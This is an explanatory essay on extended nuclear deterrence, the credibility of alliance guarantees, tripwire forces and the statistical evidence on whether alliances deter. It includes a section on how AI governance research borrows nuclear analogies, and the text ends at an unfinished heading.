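# Extended deterrence, asymmetric alliances and nuclear crises, and what they imply for AI governance

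## What are extended deterrence, asymmetric alliances and nuclear crises?

Extended deterrence means preventing an attack on another state by threatening to respond on its behalf. When nuclear weapons back the threat, the policy is usually called extended nuclear deterrence, or more loosely a "nuclear umbrella". The United States has provided one to its European allies since the early 1950s, and also covers several allies in Asia and the Pacific. The best-known statement of the policy's difficulty dates from 1961, when President Charles de Gaulle of France asked President John F. Kennedy whether the United States would be ready "to trade New York for Paris". *The Tangled Fates of Pittsburgh and Paris* (Pauly 2017) quotes the line from an American record of their talks. Strategists later asked the same question about other pairs of cities, such as Boston and Bonn.

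The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961) records de Gaulle's doubts about American protection of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). He told Kennedy that the United States had a practical monopoly of nuclear weapons when the alliance began, but that the Americans and the Soviets could now destroy each other. An American president would therefore find it extremely difficult to order a nuclear strike, and de Gaulle expected one to do so only if the United States felt its own territory was directly threatened. Kennedy answered that losing Europe would mean certain defeat for the United States, and that American troops were in Europe so that any attack on the allies would automatically be an attack on America too. When he asked how France, once it had its own bomb, would convince the Germans that it would use the weapon for them, de Gaulle replied that the Rhine is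 much narrower than the Atlantic.

Rühle (2026), in *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, objects that the answer will always be no if the question is asked so starkly, because a president's main duty is to his or her own nation. On this account, Washington promised only that it would not rule out a nuclear response to an attack on an ally, and never promised a trade of cities. That promise is easier to keep, but it leaves open the question that troubled de Gaulle. He wanted to know at what point the Americans would use the weapons, and suspected that in Kennedy's place he would not know either.

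### Kinds of deterrence

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making the act look too harmful to them or too unlikely to succeed. The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word "compellence" for trying to make someone do something, or undo what they have already done. The United States practiced deterrence when it warned the Soviet Union not to seize West Berlin, and compellence when it demanded in 1962 that the Soviets remove their missiles from Cuba. Most strategists think compellence is harder, because the target has to give way in public.

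A state that deters by punishment threatens to harm the attacker, for example by striking its cities or industry, even if the attack succeeds, while a state that deters by denial puts enough force in the way to make the attack fail. NATO did some of both. De Gaulle described its conventional forces as a shield that would hold long enough for the American nuclear forces to deploy, so the conventional forces offered a degree of denial and the nuclear forces threatened punishment. Most policies mix the two, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which of them deterred an opponent.

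Direct deterrence protects a state's own territory. Few attackers doubt that a country will fight for its homeland, but a state has to work to convince others that it will fight for another country. *Toward a New Strategic Approach to U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (Gasser, 2025) takes this contrast from Schelling, who held that a threat to defend the homeland is credible even if it is never stated. A state's credibility here means how likely others think it is to carry out a threat or keep a promise.

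Extended deterrence also has two audiences, since both the possible attacker and the ally must believe the threat. Convincing the ally is called assurance. Gasser cites a rule of thumb from Denis Healey, Britain's defense minister in the late 1960s, that five percent credibility was enough to deter the Russians but reassuring the Europeans took ninety-five percent. The figures are rhetorical rather than measured, but the gap between them explains why an ally may keep doubting a threat that its enemy takes seriously.

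General deterrence keeps a possible attacker from seriously considering an attack, year after year. Immediate deterrence is the effort to stop a particular attack that an opponent is already considering or preparing. This is harder because by then the opponent has urgent reasons to act and may have moved troops or made public demands that would be damaging to drop.

De Gaulle's question rests on the idea of a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. If both sides have one, neither can save itself by striking first. His question was slightly premature in 1961, when the Soviet Union still had few long-range missiles, but he was right about where things were heading. Secure forces on both sides strengthen direct deterrence, but they also make it more dangerous for either power to use nuclear weapons on behalf of an ally.

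The patron is the strong state that gives protection, and the protégé is the weaker state that receives it. A guarantee is the patron's promise to defend the protégé if someone attacks it. The patron need not promise to use any particular weapon, so Rühle considers the common phrase "nuclear guarantee" a mistake. An asymmetric alliance is an alliance between states of very unequal power, and its members usually want different things from it. Kennedy named Italy, Turkey and Greece as countries that would never have nuclear weapons and would have to rely on the guarantee of others. A protégé in that position fears that the patron will leave it undefended or draw it into a war it does not want. Scholars call these two fears abandonment and entrapment.

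France in 1961 did not fit the pattern well. It was a protégé about to acquire its own nuclear force, and de Gaulle distinguished the alliance, whose necessity nobody questioned, from the organization that had grown on top of it. He wanted the American promise of protection but would not accept merging French defense into a common one under American command.

### Who decides on nuclear use

Rühle counts more than 30 countries that rely on the American nuclear umbrella today. According to Gasser, the countries with explicit, formal guarantees of extended nuclear deterrence are NATO's members, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Research focuses mainly on NATO and the American alliances with Japan and South Korea.

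In all three, only the American president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this "sole authority" to a policy that the National Security Council adopted in 1948. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the president may ask military advisers for their opinion, and they must then transmit and carry out the order.

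NATO has built institutions and procedures around that decision, although its founding treaty mentions neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear deterrence, as Chatham House's *NATO nuclear policy* (2021) notes. The senior body is the Nuclear Planning Group, which dates from 1966. NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)* (2026) describes it as a forum for consultation and decisions on nuclear policy, planning, forces and exercises. Under nuclear sharing, the United States also stations warheads in Europe that European aircraft and crews would deliver in wartime. During the Cold War, Gasser writes, releasing such weapons required authorization from both the American president and the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main political body. Allies can therefore withhold their consent or their aircraft, but they cannot order the use of an American weapon. The British prime minister and the French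 president decide whether to use their own countries' nuclear weapons.

Japan and South Korea have no nuclear sharing and no collective body like NATO's. The United States has instead offered them closer consultation, which Rühle compares to the work of the Nuclear Planning Group.

A promise to consult an ally can exclude the emergencies in which the ally would most want a say. During the Paris visit, Kennedy promised de Gaulle that he would consult France before using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, as his predecessor had already promised Britain. A second State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961) records that Kennedy made an exception for an attack so imminent that it threatened American survival.

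### What a nuclear crisis is

A nuclear crisis is a confrontation, involving at least one nuclear-armed state, in which leaders believe that something vital is at stake, that they have little time, and that the chance of fighting that could turn nuclear has risen. Peacetime rivalry lacks this time pressure, and rivals may build weapons and court allies against each other for decades while general deterrence discourages attack. A crisis also differs from a war, in which the two sides are already fighting on a large scale, because they are still bargaining, mostly through threats and limited military moves, and either can still step back. These distinctions are not always sharp. For example, Soviet and Chinese troops killed one another on their common border in 1969, but historians usually treat the conflict as a crisis rather than a war.

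Kennedy and de Gaulle spoke on the eve of a nuclear crisis. Kennedy was about to meet the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna, and both presidents expected trouble over Berlin. One exchange in the State Department record shows how a crisis can divide a patron and its protégé. Some American companies and battalions had their own nuclear weapons, and Kennedy feared that a local incident, in Berlin for example, might lead to their use. To make an accidental nuclear war less likely, he wanted stronger conventional forces and a higher threshold for nuclear use, and he described both as a matter of control. De Gaulle took the higher threshold to mean that the United States had decided there were cases in which it would not use the weapons at all, which to him weakened the American promise to defend its allies.

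### How AI governance came to borrow from nuclear strategy

People who study AI governance have borrowed much of this vocabulary and added a few terms. Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Computing power, or "compute", is the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models, and it comes from specialized chips in large data centers. A decision-support system is software that gives assessments or options to the people making a decision, such as a program that estimates what a neighbor's troop movements mean for use by a general's staff.

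The fullest account of how AI governance research borrows from nuclear history is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review by Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University. She found 43 English-language works that use the nuclear past to draw lessons for AI by searching two citation databases, a preprint server and the web, then following up reference lists. These works usually justify the comparison by noting that both technologies have civilian and military uses, came out of scientific breakthroughs, matter a great deal to states and could do harm on a global scale. Competition between the United States and China also calls the Cold War to mind. Politicians and companies were using the analogy anyway when they called for a Manhattan Project for AI or an AI counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects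 civilian nuclear programs.

Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address. One set studies the years when nuclear technology was new, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed attempts at international control after 1945. These works often discuss the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international organization. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at the research institute RAND believe the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to lock in the American lead. Another set deals with international security and strategy, including deterrence. Its most prominent example of deterrence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that states deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

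The main issue in the largest institutional debate, which concerns treaties and international bodies, is verification. Inspectors can find and weigh uranium, but software is easy to copy and hard to detect. Several authors therefore want to govern chips as the nuclear regime governs fissile material. Proponents admit that the parallel has limits, since chips give off no radiation and controlling them may no longer help once someone releases a trained model. The remaining works draw lessons for domestic safety regulation from nuclear power stations, such as who pays after an accident and who must show in advance that a plant is safe.

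Critics of the analogy say that nuclear weapons and AI differ too much. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms that governments controlled from the start, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that private firms are developing at great speed, and no disaster like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Hatz accepts nearly all of this but still defends the comparison, which can be useful even if AI does not closely resemble a nuclear weapon. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts for describing the AI contest, including how it differs from the nuclear one, and its failures serve as warnings. Bold proposals for AI are also easier to discuss because statesmen once seriously discussed giving the bomb to an international authority.

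The defense is persuasive but limited. Evidence that scholars gathered for a concept in its original setting does not automatically carry over to a new one. The selection of works also matters, because the review included only those that engage with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI, and authors who think the analogy worthless seldom write such works. Hatz also reports cautions from the reviewed authors that historical events cannot be rerun under other conditions, that the nuclear age happened only once, and that the surviving record may be biased. AI also changes so fast that the best comparison may change before researchers have finished studying the last one.

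A more obvious gap for the study of alliances is that these works hardly cover patrons and protégés, or the question of who would take a risk for whom. They deal almost entirely with deterrence between rival great powers, each protecting itself.

### AI as a tool and AI as the object of rivalry

Discussions of AI and nuclear strategy cover two different subjects. The first is AI as a tool that people use in a crisis. If a confrontation over Berlin happened now, a decision-support system might summarize intercepted messages for the president's staff quickly and wrongly, but the dispute would still be about Berlin. The second is disputes between states over AI capability itself. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence project might threaten the data centers used for it.

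The distinction determines what evidence is available. Researchers can study AI as a tool fairly directly, by putting officers or language models into simulated crises and varying what they see, and can compare the results with real crises. No crisis over a bid for superintelligence has occurred, so arguments about one rest on theory, formal models and analogy. The works in Hatz's review focus more on AI as an object of competition and regulation. The review's selection rules excluded works that argue for extending existing agreements or law to particular uses, such as AI-enabled weapons and military decision support.

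Scholars in the review tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, arguing that AI is not a single weapon, but they accept that a wider technology race can contain an arms race in military applications. The two races are hard to separate because they use the same inputs. A government that restricts sales of advanced chips to slow a rival's progress toward superintelligence also slows the rival's work on military software, and the rival cannot be sure which one the restriction was meant to slow.

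## What makes a promise to fight for an ally believable?

A patron makes its promise in peacetime but has to keep it in wartime, when doing so may have become very dangerous. This is why de Gaulle doubted that the United States would risk New York to defend Paris. An attacker can see the danger too, so it may doubt even a sincere promise, because a president who means it in peacetime may still decide not to keep it after an attack.

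The difficulty had already become apparent in 1954, when Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced a policy of "massive retaliation", under which even minor aggression against an ally could bring general nuclear war. Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to *Untied Hands*, recounts the objection from Schelling and others that the policy left America to choose between suicide and surrender, and that an enemy might guess it would rather surrender an ally's territory.

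### A simple model

Suppose a challenger is considering an attack on the protégé. It gains G if the patron stays out and loses C if the patron fights. Let p be the chance, in the challenger's eyes, that the patron will fight. On average the attack is then worth (1 − p)G − pC, and the challenger holds back when this is negative, which happens when

p > G / (G + C).

If G is 10 and C is 90, the threshold is 10 percent. Healey's five percent would be enough if a war cost the attacker nineteen times what a conquest would bring, as a nuclear war might. A promise can therefore deter an attacker who thinks it will probably be broken.

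For the patron, let V be the value of saving the ally, K the cost of the war, and a the cost of breaking its word, such as lost votes at home or lost trust among other allies. Fighting is worth V − K and staying out is worth −a, so the patron fights when

V + a > K.

Suppose an ally is worth 20 to its patron. If the attacker cannot retaliate, the patron's loss from fighting, K, might be only 15, so the patron would fight even if it had promised nothing. If retaliation raises K to 50, the patron fights only if its loss from breaking the promise, a, exceeds 30.

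The challenger's uncertainty links the two conditions. It may have a fair idea of V and K but only guess at a. If it thinks a is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 40, it sees a 25 percent chance that a exceeds 30 and the patron responds, which is easily enough to deter it. If it thinks the range is only 0 to 32, the chance of a response falls to about 6 percent and it attacks. Fairly small changes in how much a patron seems to mind breaking its word can therefore determine whether the challenger attacks.

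The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a lot. It assumes that the challenger loses nothing by waiting. If the challenger expected to lose 20 by not attacking, perhaps because the patron's ally was rearming, the threshold would rise from 10 to 30 percent. The model also assumes that a patron that fights will save the ally. If the patron has only an even chance of success, the expected value of saving the ally falls from 20 to 10, and a must exceed 40. The patron can only fight or stay out, whereas governments can also send weapons or a few squadrons. Finally, war in the model starts only when someone chooses it, but much strategic writing concerns crises in which both sides run a risk that neither fully controls.

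### Schelling's devices

A patron usually cannot make an ally more valuable or a nuclear war less destructive, but it may be able to change its own incentives. Schelling explained this idea in a 1956 essay on bargaining. A seller has reason to doubt a buyer who calls an offer final, because the buyer would benefit from saying so even if it were false. To be believed, the buyer must make it impossible, or very expensive, to pay more. Schelling applied the same reasoning to threats of war. In a passage of the essay that Reiter quotes, he wrote that a state seeking maximum credibility should leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" in carrying out its threat.

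A treaty does this by raising *a*. The patron stakes its reputation on the ally's defense, and a patron with dozens of treaties may fear that breaking one will cast doubt on the others. Schelling understood the alliances the United States built after 1945 in this way.

Schelling thought soldiers could make a promise to fight more believable than a treaty could. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), by the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast, defines a tripwire force as one too small to stop an attack or slow it much. Schelling's example was the garrison of West Berlin, with about 7,000 Americans among 12,000 allied troops, deep inside East Germany. When he asked what so few could do against the Red Army, he answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would make it very hard for Washington to stay out, because the public might demand revenge and the country's reputation would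 suffer if it let an enemy overrun its own troops. Politicians would also find it harder to explain away dead soldiers than to argue about the wording of a treaty.

The most extreme device is for the leader to delegate the decision to someone or something that will not hesitate. Schelling advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a computer sets off a "doomsday machine" if the enemy attacks. Nobody compares V + a with K under such a system, since nobody is choosing. But the system would also carry out the threat after a false alarm. Reiter finds that states have not given computers the power to start a war, and that even the Soviet Perimeter system, the "Dead Hand" of popular accounts, did not have that power.

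### Signals that a bluffer will not copy

Schelling's devices make a state more willing to fight. A state may also want to show that it was already willing, which it can do by taking an action that a less willing state would avoid. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways of doing this. A leader ties hands by creating a penalty that applies only if he or she fails to follow through. Public threats are the usual example, since voters may punish a leader who backs down. Scholars call that punishment an audience cost. A leader sinks costs by spending money up front that can't be recovered whatever happens, for instance on mobilizing troops.

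A state can make its promise more believable by tying its hands, which means arranging to be penalized if it backs down. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that a state that really intends to fight never expects to suffer this penalty, while a bluffer expects to suffer it if challenged. The honest state can therefore make its commitment as strong as it likes. A cautious commitment may even suggest weakness, because a determined state would have had no reason to hold back. Sunk costs, which a state bears whether or not it fights, fall on honest and dishonest states alike, so they separate the two only if they are too high for a bluffer but still worth bearing for a state that means it.

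Slantchev (2014) gives a numerical example in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes. A state that makes a threat gets 10 if its opponent gives way and loses 10 if it gives way itself, and the status quo is worth 0. In a war, a weak state loses 12 but a tough one loses only 1. Suppose that by escalating, for example by putting forces on alert, a weak state loses 11 and a tough one loses 5. The weak state would end up at 10 − 11 = −1 even if its bluff worked, so it does not try. The tough state gets 10 − 5 = 5 if its opponent gives way, and the opponent can conclude that any state that escalates is tough. If the weak state loses only 7 by escalating, a successful bluff is worth 3 and some weak states will try it. Even then, the opponent resists less often, and war is about a third as likely, compared with a case where escalating involves no loss.

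The sunk cost does not change the weak state's later choice. It has spent the 11 either way, so if the opponent resists, backing down is still better for it than war. With an audience cost of 6, the weak state would lose 16 by backing down, more than the 12 it would lose in a war, so it will fight where it would otherwise have given way. This helps explain why Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands creates a greater risk of war.

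Fearon also found that leaders in his model never bluff with either kind of signal, and noted the puzzle that real leaders sometimes do. One explanation is that real signals usually have more than one effect. Mobilization costs money whether or not war comes, but it also improves a state's chances if it does. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, modeled both effects together and found that bluffing becomes possible. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a dissertation on mobilization, adds that a state pessimistic about deterrence can do better by mobilizing than by tying its hands, because mobilization is still useful if deterrence fails.

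Quek (2020) argues in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that Fearon's distinction combines two separate questions: whether a state bears a loss now or later, and whether the loss depends on its keeping its word. Each question has two possible answers, which gives four kinds of signal.

| | Cost is the same whether or not the state keeps its word | Cost depends on whether it keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
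| **Paid now** | Sunk costs: building a base on an ally's territory | Reducible costs: buying weapons or shelters that pay off only if war comes |
| **Paid later** | Installment costs: running the base year after year | Tied hands: punishment for backing down |

Installment costs matter a great deal for alliances because protection lasts for decades. Quek very roughly estimates that keeping 20 nuclear warheads at one European base costs about $260 million a year, whereas the special facilities for storing them cost $384 million in all. But a patron can stop paying installments, so an ally has to judge whether the payments will continue. Reducible costs make a promise more believable because the state recovers part of its outlay if it fights. During the Cuban crisis, Kennedy evacuated military families from the American base at Guantanamo. This lowered the human cost of fighting, and so made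 K smaller in the simple model, although it did nothing to help win a battle.

Quek tested all four kinds of signal in experiments on 1,707 American adults, who read that one country had threatened another over a piece of territory. The signal's cost was zero, low (2 out of 10) or high (10 out of 10), and respondents rated the threat's credibility from 0 to 6. Low costs raised credibility only when they were reducible. With reducible costs, the average rating rose from 3.11 at zero cost to 4.04 at low cost and 4.95 at high cost. High sunk costs raised it from 3.42 to 4.27, and tying hands at high cost raised it from 4.45 to 4.91. The effect of high installment costs was too small to distinguish from chance.

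The ratings for costless threats are a reason for caution, because equivalent threats received average ratings from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on how Quek described them. That gap is larger than the effect of high costs in three of the four experiments. The respondents were also judging a country's threat in its own dispute, which is easier to believe than a promise to fight in someone else's.

### Do states really tie their hands?

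Reiter accepts that some of Schelling's devices would make a promise more credible and thinks governments avoid them for that reason. A state that ties its hands may have to fight what Reiter calls the wrong war, one it would rather have stayed out of. In the simple model, suppose a patron raises a to 35 because it expects a war to cost 50. It will now fight any war that costs less than 55, including one that costs 54, for an ally worth 20. Without the commitment it would have stayed out and lost only the ally. Governments know they cannot foresee the circumstances of future wars, so according to Reiter they prefer to sink costs or to make promises with a way out.

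Reiter finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language that lets a member argue that it can stay out of a war without violating the treaty. The North Atlantic Treaty, for example, covers only a certain area and lets each member decide what help to give. *The Flexibility of America's Cold War Alliances* (Reiter 2025) describes how the United States used such language in the Manila Pact, a 1954 treaty for the defense of Southeast Asia. Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy, Johnson, Nixon and Ford all relied on the pact's loopholes to stay out of conflicts involving Laos, Pakistan or South Vietnam. Johnson, for example, did so when India and Pakistan went to war in 1965.

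Vietnam is the exception. Johnson knew in 1964 that the Manila Pact gave him a way to stay out of the war, but felt unable to use it. Reiter treats this as one unusual decision among many, which is fair when counting cases, but it led to America's longest and bloodiest war of the period. The treaty had plenty of loopholes, so a leader can evidently feel bound to do more than the text requires.

Reiter concedes that states sometimes tie their hands, but only as much as they think necessary. The best reply to him is that deterrence may not need more than that. If a challenger holds back at a 10 percent chance of war, a treaty with loopholes can be enough, provided that using them would still be embarrassing. On this view, Schelling exaggerated how tightly states bind themselves but was right about the mechanism, which has some statistical support. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates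 that in 78 percent of pairs of states, higher audience costs would make a country stand firm more often. Reiter is mainly asking whether governments choose to bind themselves, so this estimate does not refute him, but it does suggest that they can end up partly bound without having chosen it.

American presidents' motives for sending troops to Europe are hard to establish. Reiter concludes that neither Truman, Eisenhower nor Kennedy sent small contingents there to tie American hands, yet Kennedy described the troops to de Gaulle as a commitment of this kind. He may have said so only to calm a worried ally, and the American army in Germany was far too large to be just a tripwire. The Soviets also had to judge what the troops would cause Washington to do, whatever the reason for sending them.

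### Evidence on tripwire forces

West Berlin is weak evidence that tripwires work, though it is their most famous apparent success. *The Truth About Tripwires* reports that the archives opened since Schelling wrote contain no sign that Stalin or Khrushchev meant to invade the city. East German and Soviet leaders talked about stopping the flow of refugees and closing access to West Berlin, but not about invading, even as a contingency. The garrison may be part of the reason they didn't consider an invasion, but nobody can identify an attack that it prevented.

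*The Truth About Tripwires* also questions whether soldiers' deaths force a government to fight. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 men, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. The United States withdrew from Beirut and Mogadishu after losing peacekeepers there in 1983 and 1993. An attacker that expects the patron to want revenge may still hope for a fait accompli, a conquest so quick that reinforcements come too late. The patron must then retake the territory instead of defending it, which raises K and lowers the odds of success.

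Korea is the main historical test, and a large American force there apparently deterred an attack that a small one did not. Kim Il Sung asked Stalin in March 1949 to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there, and refused when Kim said as many as 20,000. By September the North Koreans put the number at between 500 and 2,400. Stalin approved the plan in April 1950 after Kim had persuaded him that the war would last only days, and insisted that the Americans "should not have time to come to their senses".

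Some historians instead blame a January 1950 speech in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson seemed to leave South Korea outside the line that America would defend. Reiter and Poast answer that Soviet and Chinese officials privately called the speech a "smokescreen", and that Stalin still worried about American intervention afterwards. That is a good answer on the speech, but between Stalin's refusal and his approval of the invasion, the Soviet Union had also tested an atomic bomb and the Communists had won the civil war in China. South Korea had no defense treaty with the United States, so the case does not show how a tripwire works when it backs up a formal promise. The United States also did fight, despite having so few troops there.

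Survey experiments allow a cleaner test, though only of public opinion. *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (Good Authority, 2018) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward showed 1,200 Americans pairs of scenarios where one country attacked another, varying 15 features at random. Support for intervention was about three percentage points higher when American troops were stationed in the victim's country, whether they numbered a few thousand or tens of thousands. A treaty added about five points. Support fell by about 15 points if the operation would probably fail, and by about 17 if the United States expected more than 10,000 casualties rather than several hundred.

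The troops in those scenarios had not been attacked, so the experiment did not test Schelling's main point about soldiers' deaths. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) did, and found that attacks on American troops raised support for escalation only modestly, more because people wanted revenge than because they were concerned about reputation. In *The tripwire effect* (2023), Musgrave and Ward again found that the effect was at best far weaker than many analysts and policymakers assume.

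These results are strong evidence against the idea that a few deaths would leave a president no choice, but weaker evidence against the idea that tripwires help to deter. Presidents do not decide by poll, and troops under fire shoot back whether or not the public wants a war. A modest rise in the chance of intervention can also deter a challenger that is only just willing to attack. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a dissertation that defends tripwires, argues that a small force does tie a patron's hands because an attack on it arouses nationalism at home. The surveys suggest that this reaction is weaker than the theory requires, at least among Americans asked about a hypothetical war.

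Allies seem to prefer troops that can fight. Mastro's *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia* discusses a survey by Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which defense experts in the Baltic states and Central Europe said a large ground force or permanent base made them feel safest. Mastro doubts that this finding applies to Asia, and objects that a force is a tripwire because it is in danger, not because it is small. On that view, a large American base within range of Chinese missiles is also a tripwire, so allies don't always have to choose between a tripwire and a force that can fight.

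### Does a patron's record matter?

Much of this reasoning assumes that breaking a promise hurts a state because others will remember. Some scholars doubt that they do. Daryl Press studied how German leaders judged Britain and France during the crises of the 1930s, when both countries gave way repeatedly. He found that the Germans believed Allied threats when the military balance favored the Allies and dismissed them when it had shifted toward Germany. If reputation were decisive, each retreat should have made the next threat less believable. Press therefore argues that leaders in a crisis look at the current stakes and balance of forces and pay little attention to an opponent's record.

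Critics reply in *What American Credibility Myth?* (War on the Rocks) that the past can influence leaders even when they do not talk about it. Earlier British retreats, for example, could have shaped a German general's opinion in 1938 that the British lacked resolve, even if he never cited them. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because documents that do not mention past behavior no longer count as evidence against it. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review of recent books, finds a step toward consensus that reputation matters and concludes that the books help clarify when it matters most.

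Current arguments about American policy have the same problem. Republican critics said that the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan damaged America's reputation and led to Russia's invasion of Ukraine six months later. A simpler explanation, based on Press's view, is that Ukraine had no American guarantee and looked much weaker than Russia. The order of events fits both explanations.

If Press is right, a patron should spend its money on forces that can defend the ally, and need not fight in a place of little value just to protect its reputation. If the critics are right, abandoning a minor commitment may weaken a major one. But even if opponents ignore a patron's reputation, it can affect events because the patron's own leaders may believe it matters. They will then count the loss of reputation as part of *a*, and fight in cases where *V* and *K* alone would have kept them out. An adversary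 that looks only at present interests and forces could badly misjudge such a patron.

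## Do nuclear guarantees prevent attacks on allies?

The Soviet Union never invaded a member of NATO. This could be because the American guarantee worked or because Soviet leaders never meant to invade. Historians can sometimes use archives to tell which explanation is right for a single crisis, but governments leave no record of attacks they never considered. Political scientists have therefore compared many countries over long periods to see whether those with a protector suffer fewer attacks.

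### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing attack rates between protected and unprotected countries can mislead, because patrons choose which countries to protect. Suppose a guarantee halves the risk of attack, and that without one the risk over a decade is 10 percent for countries in dangerous places and 1 percent for those in quiet ones. If only the endangered countries get guarantees, their risk falls to 5 percent. That is still five times the risk of the unprotected countries, so the guarantees seem to cause attacks. If a cautious patron protects only the quiet countries, their risk falls to 0.5 percent, against 10 percent for the rest, and the guarantees seem to prevent nearly all attacks.

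Both kinds of selection happen. Threatened states look for protectors. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay also cite scholars who think leaders avoid partners likely to behave recklessly, or restrain them by treaty. For example, when the United States signed a defense treaty with Taiwan in 1954, it also obtained a written understanding that Taiwan would not use force without American agreement, except in self-defense.

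Researchers can adjust for distance, military strength and past fighting, but they have no good measure of what a possible attacker wants or how reliable it thinks the patron is. Both affect which states get a guarantee and which get attacked.

### Crises in which an attack was already threatened

Paul Huth and Bruce Russett's *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), an early and influential statistical study, examined immediate deterrence. It identified 54 crises between 1900 and 1980 in which one state threatened to attack another, the protégé, and a third state, the patron, tried to prevent the attack by threatening to respond. The patron succeeded in 31 of them, or 57 percent. Success was more likely when the patron and protégé had close economic and military ties, and when the local balance of forces favored the defense. Nuclear weapons made at most a marginal difference. Oddly, deterrence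 failed more often when the patron and protégé had a formal alliance.

James Fearon offered an explanation in 1994. A challenger knows about a treaty before it starts a crisis, so the treaty deters all but the most determined challengers from starting one. Suppose 100 states each want to attack another state. If the targets have no treaties, 40 challengers start a crisis and 15 of those attack, so deterrence fails in 38 percent of crises. If the targets have treaties, only 10 challengers start a crisis but 6 of those attack, a failure rate of 60 percent. The treaties have prevented nine attacks, yet anyone who looks only at crises would conclude that they do harm. The same reasoning may explain the weak result on nuclear weapons.

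Other critics disputed the list of cases. In 1990, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein rejected most of the entries, often because they saw no evidence that the supposed attacker had intended to attack. Huth and Russett defended their coding, but the list is short enough that a handful of disputed cases can change the result.

### Defense pacts in ordinary years

One way around Fearon's problem is to include the years in which nothing happened. Leeds (2003), in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, did this for 1816 to 1944. Each observation was a pair of countries in a given year, with one as the possible attacker and the other as its target, and each pair appears again with the roles reversed. Leeds examined whether the possible attacker started a militarized dispute, meaning that it threatened, displayed or used military force, including actions far short of war.

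Leeds argued that alliances matter because a possible attacker can learn from them who else is likely to join in, so different treaties should have different effects. The estimates supported this. A pact that committed others to defend the target lowered the chance of a dispute by a little over a quarter, while an ally's promise to join the attacker or stay neutral raised it by about half. A study that treats all alliances alike could easily miss both effects.

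Johnson and Leeds (2011), in *Defense Pacts*, extended the period to 2001. They again found that countries with defense pacts came under attack less often, and also that they were no more likely to attack others. But most of the years this work covers were before nuclear weapons existed, and most of the pacts did not involve a nuclear power.

### Nuclear allies and weapons on their soil

*Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) is the most direct test of nuclear guarantees. It uses data for 1950 to 2000 to test whether a nuclear power can protect a friend simply by announcing a commitment, or must also put nuclear weapons on the friend's territory. Fuhrmann and Sechser used declassified documents and other historical sources to identify all 23 publicly known foreign nuclear deployments between 1945 and 2000, which were made by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain.

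Countries allied with a nuclear power were less likely to be attacked, and these alliances deterred attacks far better than alliances with non-nuclear powers. But hosting the ally's nuclear weapons added no measurable protection. Fuhrmann and Sechser, summarizing their research in *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014), call the difference in attacks between hosts and other countries statistically negligible and conclude that the case for keeping American nuclear weapons in Europe is particularly weak.

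The result seems to favor tying hands over sunk costs, if a treaty ties the patron's hands and a deployment is a cost paid in advance, but neither label fits very well. Storing warheads costs money every year, so it is closer to what Quek calls an installment cost. Weapons in the path of an invasion would also force the patron to make a decision, as a tripwire is supposed to. Treaties usually contain the loopholes that Reiter describes. A patron may also sign a treaty because it already values the ally highly, in which case the attacker may be responding to the patron's interests rather than its promise.

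The effect of a second signal is also hard to measure, because the first may already be enough to deter attacks. In the previous section's first example, a 10 percent chance that the patron would fight was enough. If a treaty already puts that chance at 20 percent, sending warheads might double it to 40 percent without preventing a single attack. Most host countries were already allies of the state that sent the weapons, so the finding is better evidence that warheads add little deterrence to an existing treaty than that sunk costs fail as signals.

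The choice of hosts could also hide a protective effect. If patrons sent weapons to the allies in most danger, such as West Germany, equal rates of attack on hosts and non-hosts would mean that the weapons had helped. This problem is less serious if patrons had other reasons for sending them. Sorg's dissertation on American nuclear deployments found that the desire to reassure allies and project power explained them better than extended deterrence did, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

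Finally, attacks are rare, so a real halving of the risk could easily go undetected. Suppose the hosts as a group would be expected to suffer eight attacks without the weapons and four with them. Even if the weapons had no effect, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing four or fewer attacks. The result also concerns nuclear weapons, not troops. In *Being There*, Gartzke and Kagotani (2017) argue that lasting deployments on an ally's territory make a commitment more credible, while forces kept nearby can still intervene but leave more doubt about whether they will.

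### The dispute over whether alliances deter at all
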